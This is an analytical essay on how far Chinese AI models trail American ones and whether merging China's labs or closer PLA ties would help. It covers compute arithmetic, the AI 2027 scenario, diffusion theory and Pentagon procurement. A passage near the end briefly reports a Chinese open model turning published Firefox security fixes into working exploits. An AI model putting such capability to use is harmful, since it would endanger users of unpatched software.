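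The PLA's lag behind the American AI frontier is the time by which Chinese developers trail American ones plus the time PLA units take to start using a new Chinese model. Suppose the best Chinese model is seven months behind the best American one, and PLA units start using a Chinese model one month after its release. The PLA is then eight months behind the American frontier. If American units take a year to start using a new American model, they are twelve months behind, so the PLA has better tools even though China's developers are behind. The one month and the year are invented numbers used for illustration.

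Closer coordination could easily speed up the military's use of AI while slowing progress at the companies. If Beijing sent a hundred DeepSeek engineers to a navy laboratory for a year, the navy would probably get better software sooner, and DeepSeek's next model would probably come out later. The Hoover Institution counted 356 authors on the company's papers up to April 2026, so a hundred people would be a large part of its research staff. Moving chips from companies to the military would involve the same tradeoff. Publishing open weights is one of the few things that helps both, since it brings a developer users around the world and gives the PLA a free model.

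### How far behind Chinese models are

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, compared open-weight models with closed ones in December 2026 on a fixed version of an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he found the closed model that had already reached the same score and counted the days between the two releases. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score. By 3 December, 93 days after Fable 5.1's release, no open model had scored higher.

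Most other estimates are larger. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers one from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. Dima's *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate of its own lead.

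| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with public closed models | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open with closed models, by the length of task they can complete | 4.4 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Leading Chinese open models with closed ones | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open with closed models, in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
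| Epoch AI, long-run average | Chinese models with the American frontier | About 7 months |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | Its own lead over the main Chinese developers | 6–12 months |

The smaller estimates probably understate China's lag. They are based on public releases, and American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the gap for this reason, and Anthropic's data support an adjustment of about that size. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives test results for three unreleased Claude models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's essay, Anthropic's best public model scored 179.4 on a general index of capability, while a model the company already had in September scored 181.8.

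But the gap has narrowed. The British institute put it at six to ten months for most of 2025. China's developers therefore caught up somewhat under the present loose arrangement, without a national merger or much visible help from the PLA.

Some of that catching up came from following the Americans closely, which ChinaTalk compares to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. Chinese labs train on the answers of American models (a method called distillation), buy training datasets a few months later at a fraction of the price, and copy methods that others have already shown to work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which ought to give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation closes about half of that. This leaves six and a half months, which is close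 to the gap Epoch measures, although IFP had little evidence on distillation.

### What developers gain from keeping their distance

Chinese labs have repeatedly overtaken one another in 2026. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 each led the open models on the Artificial Analysis index before Zhipu's GLM-5.2 took first place in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and three days later Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that it claimed was second only to Claude Fable 5.

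If China's AI companies had been merged into one national laboratory, it would have had no Chinese rival to respond to within three days. It is harder to say how much of the speed comes from rivalry, because the companies also had growing budgets and better American models to learn from. Some of the rivals also have ties to each other, as Alibaba is one of Moonshot's investors.

Closer military ties could also drive away Chinese developers' foreign users. By August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, were open-weight models built in China, according to Tom's Hardware. But closed models took 96 percent of the marketplace's revenue between May and September 2025, so for now foreign customers probably give Chinese developers more feedback and reputation than income. In late 2025, Understanding AI's *The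 best Chinese open-weight models* described several organisations that could not use Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. A developer that openly worked with the PLA would presumably lose more such customers.

Secrecy would also make hiring harder. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese labs already struggle to attract researchers who live in the United States. They pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips for trying out new ideas. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Those who return can matter a great deal, and they include the head of Moonshot and Tencent's chief AI scientist. The nationality and residence rules for classified work would keep some returnees out.

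### What the separation costs

The best argument for closer coordination is that Chinese labs have too few chips and spread them over many projects. Several companies train similar models at the same time, and each has to repeat experiments that the others have already run.

Chinese companies also keep their data apart. Qian describes WeChat and Rednote, two of the country's largest social platforms, as "walled gardens" that outsiders can't search, and says Chinese companies have little incentive to exchange data. Only about 1.1 percent of the web is in Chinese, so a national pool of this material would give Chinese developers something that Americans lack. But it would mostly help with the early stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of ordinary text. More of the recent gains come from later stages, which need carefully made exercises and examples, and chat messages are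 a poor substitute for those.

Chinese companies seem to work separately even when they copy other companies' models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of copying its models through about 13 million exchanges and Alibaba of doing so through 151 million, both aimed largely at programming. If the accusations are right, the two companies separately collected similar material that one could have collected for both.

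China's history also gives some support to central direction. Its nuclear and space programmes brought scattered scientists together under the Party's leadership, and within six years the country tested an atomic bomb and a hydrogen bomb and launched a satellite. Other countries had already shown that these goals were reachable. Chinese AI developers are mostly in the same position, because they can see what American models do before they build their own. A merged programme might therefore do quite well at catching up but much less well at getting ahead, when nobody knows which ideas will work.

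The separation holds back the PLA in a different way. The engineers who are best at training models work on chatbots and programming tools, while the PLA's sonar and targeting problems go mostly to integrators, conglomerates and universities. This need not slow down frontier models, and may even speed them up by keeping those engineers on commercial work.

### If four labs merged

If four equally large Chinese labs pooled all their chips for a single training run (the long computation in which a model learns its parameters), the run could be four times larger than any of them could manage alone. How much this would help depends on how fast the leading labs' computing power grows anyway.

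Epoch AI's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending is only a rough measure of the size of training runs, because it also pays for experiments and for serving customers. However, in 2024 Epoch estimated that the largest training runs were growing at a similar rate, four- to fivefold a year.

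The number of years the labs would gain from the merger is the logarithm of 4 divided by the logarithm of the factor by which their chips increase each year. They would gain one year if their chips increase fourfold a year, and about fifteen months if threefold. They would gain this only once, since their chips would increase no faster after the merger than before.

A year's growth in computing power produces less than a year's AI progress, because models also improve through better algorithms, and IFP's estimate accounts for this. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, and each fourfold step is worth the same, a fourfold increase is worth six and a half months. The merger would cut the American lead from computing power to six and a half months. Chinese labs would then have less to gain from copying American models, but if distillation still closed half of that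 lead, China would be a little over three months behind.

| Way of counting | What a fourfold larger run is worth |
|---|---|
| Computing power grows threefold a year | About 15 months of growth in computing power |
| Computing power grows fourfold a year | 12 months of growth in computing power |
| IFP's estimate, before copying | About 6.5 months of progress |
| IFP's estimate, if copying recovers half of any lead | About 3 months of progress |

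Three months would be a useful gain for a country that is about seven months behind. But that gain depends on the chips working together, and the four labs would have different mixtures of Nvidia and Huawei chips in data centres far from each other. They would also still have customers to serve.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a better reason to doubt the value of one enormous run. He says that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the growth in what models can do in recent years. 凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. About 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their maximum speed could do 10^26 operations in three months. Alibaba could probably find that much computing power without merging with anyone.

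OpenAI's models show the same thing. GPT-4.5 was better than the later o3 at predicting text. Models learn this skill in the first stage of training, and it is mainly what a larger run improves. Yet GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's index and o3 scored 149, because OpenAI had trained o3 much more with reinforcement learning. The industry has since shifted computing power away from the first stage. Qian cites an estimate that this stage took 67 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and will take only 7 percent by late 2026.

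Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments. The argument for pooling is therefore stronger if the merged lab uses its chips to test more ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

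Under the formula, a lab with four times as many chips and the same number of researchers would progress about 1.9 times as fast. Merging four identical labs would also quadruple the number of researchers, so the merged lab would progress four times as fast as one of the original labs. Four separate labs would together make the same progress if they ran different experiments and shared the results. A merger would therefore help only to the extent that the labs now hide results from each other or duplicate work.

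Chinese labs hide less than American ones because they publish so many of their models, but they still withhold some information. None of the 16 notable open releases in Mozilla's survey, which came from China and elsewhere, included a full account of the training data. Pooling their knowledge would therefore help Chinese labs, though the gain is probably much less than fourfold. Beijing could get part of that gain without merging labs, for example by paying them to publish their failed experiments.

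### The merger that did not happen

*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, forecast that Beijing would merge the labs by now. In the scenario, China is short of chips and about six months behind in mid-2026, and China's leader responds by nationalising AI research. The companies begin sharing information at once, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by the fictional company "DeepCent". A huge new data centre at a nuclear power station takes most of the country's new chips.

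The scenario was about right on the gap, but nothing like the collective has appeared. In July 2026, when the scenario had China's labs starting to merge, the actual labs were trying to beat each other's models within days. Secret sharing of information would be harder to spot, but the leading researchers have not moved into a single organisation, and the companies keep releasing competing products.

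*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes Beijing's role with an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The state plans power stations, transmission lines and data centres together. Since 2022, its East Data, West Computing project has encouraged computing hubs in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheap. It guarantees Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a market through purchasing rules and tax breaks, and informally tells state-linked data centres to move away from Nvidia. Local governments compete with each other for talent and investment, and so do the companies that use this state support.

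State direction is extensive and has increased in 2026. Beijing has limited which organisations may buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and it may soon decide which models developers can release openly. These measures control what goes into the labs and what comes out, but the companies still choose their own research and keep their own staff.

The merger in the forecasters' scenario may still happen. They wrote the scenario as one plausible course of events, and chips are still scarce enough to make a merger tempting. If the gap began to widen again, perhaps because American companies got better at preventing distillation, Beijing would have a stronger reason to try it.

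### Does spreading AI matter more than inventing it?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people focus too much on who has the best model. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he separates innovation capacity, a country's ability to make breakthroughs, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through the whole economy. He argues that diffusion matters more for general-purpose technologies such as electricity and AI, which keep improving, have uses in almost every industry and bring their benefits only when other things change to fit them. A factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor gained little until its owners rearranged the machines.

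His main historical case is the United States between 1870 and 1914. He argues that the country rose by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through nearly every branch of manufacturing, which it did better than Britain or Germany, rather than by leading in new industries such as chemicals and electricity.

By this standard, Ding thought China was weak. It ranked 83rd in an international index of access to and use of digital technology, 67 places behind the United States. In 2018, fewer than half as many Chinese firms as American ones used cloud computing. China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and American companies and universities co-wrote more than twice as many AI papers as Chinese ones did.

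These figures are from 2024 or earlier, before DeepSeek's R1 led Chinese companies to rush AI into their products. Ding also cited the poor performance of large models on industrial tasks as an obstacle, and the models have improved greatly since. His theory may be right even if his description of China is out of date.

The theory needs some changes to fit a military. A national economy gains from AI through millions of small improvements that no one has to direct. A military can order all its units to adopt a tool, and it can benefit hugely from one use, such as finding submarines, even if the rest of the force still keeps records on paper. Being first with a few inventions may also matter more in a war than in an economy. Ding and Allan Dafoe nevertheless argue in *Engines of Power* (2023) that electricity changed militaries slowly and broadly, largely through the civilian industries that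 supplied them, and they expect the same of AI.

Cyber operations are a good test because the model does much of the work itself. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. A free Chinese model was therefore good enough to do real harm, whether or not an American model could have done it faster. In this case, how quickly a PLA cyber unit can put the model to use would matter most, as Ding would predict. But the defenders have models too, and if theirs are six months better, they may find and fix many of the flaws first.

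The evidence on hardware also favours Ding's view. The small gap between open and closed models applies only to the largest open models, which few people can run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, while a server with eight H200 chips, the kind that several military-linked universities wanted, has about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory. Tom's Hardware, using Mozilla's figures, reports that the best open model that fits on one server is 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on one chip is 23 points below. A PLA unit with one server could be much further behind than China's best lab, and a better model from Moonshot would not help it if that model were even larger.

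Cloud computing is the usual way around this problem, and Ding expects it to be one of the main ways AI spreads. But he notes that large Chinese state companies were reluctant to use outside data centres because they worried about security. The PLA has more reason to worry, since its secret work has to stay on closed networks. Tighter coordination could give the PLA more protected computing power, and more people and data for adapting models, without advancing the most capable models at all.

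### The Pentagon's own gap

The PLA's slow progress puts it at a disadvantage only if the Pentagon moves faster, and the Pentagon also buys slowly. The US Government Accountability Office reported in June 2025 that the largest weapons programmes are now expected to take almost 12 years to deliver a first usable version. Chinese regulations allow two or three years for developing equipment, which is much shorter, though the two figures don't cover the same stages of work.

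The Pentagon, however, has closer ties to leading American AI developers than the PLA has to China's. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At its maximum value, each would equal more than a third of the $535.5 million that CSET found in two years of published PLA contracts, though that total leaves out secret work. There is no public sign that DeepSeek or Moonshot has an agreement of this kind with the PLA.

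A company that works closely with the military can also refuse some uses of its technology. Early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement for classified work, so the military still had a frontier model, but it had fallen out with a supplier its staff already relied on.

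The American dispute arose because the two sides were working closely together. Such cooperation gives a military better models and expert help, but it also makes the military depend on people who may object to what it does. A PLA unit that has downloaded Qwen can't get into this kind of dispute with Alibaba, but it gets no help from the company either. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse the Party in public, so closer ties might cause the PLA fewer disputes than they have caused the Pentagon.

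The United States also has a clearer advantage in shared computing power. In December 2022 the Pentagon signed contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, worth up to $9 billion in total, for cloud services that cover secret and top-secret networks. An American military unit can in principle rent time on a large commercial system for classified work, while a Chinese unit may have to look for a reseller with a few restricted chips.

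In January 2026 the Pentagon set a goal of giving its users new models within 30 days of their public release. If it met that goal, the PLA could not catch up by adopting faster. Epoch finds that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, so even a PLA unit that installed each Chinese model on the day it came out would be about six months behind. If American units really take a year and the PLA takes three months, the PLA would be about two months ahead. Three months is believable for a simple tool, because the PLA's software contracts are short, but both militaries probably take far longer to adopt a system that has to work with radars, missiles and commanders.
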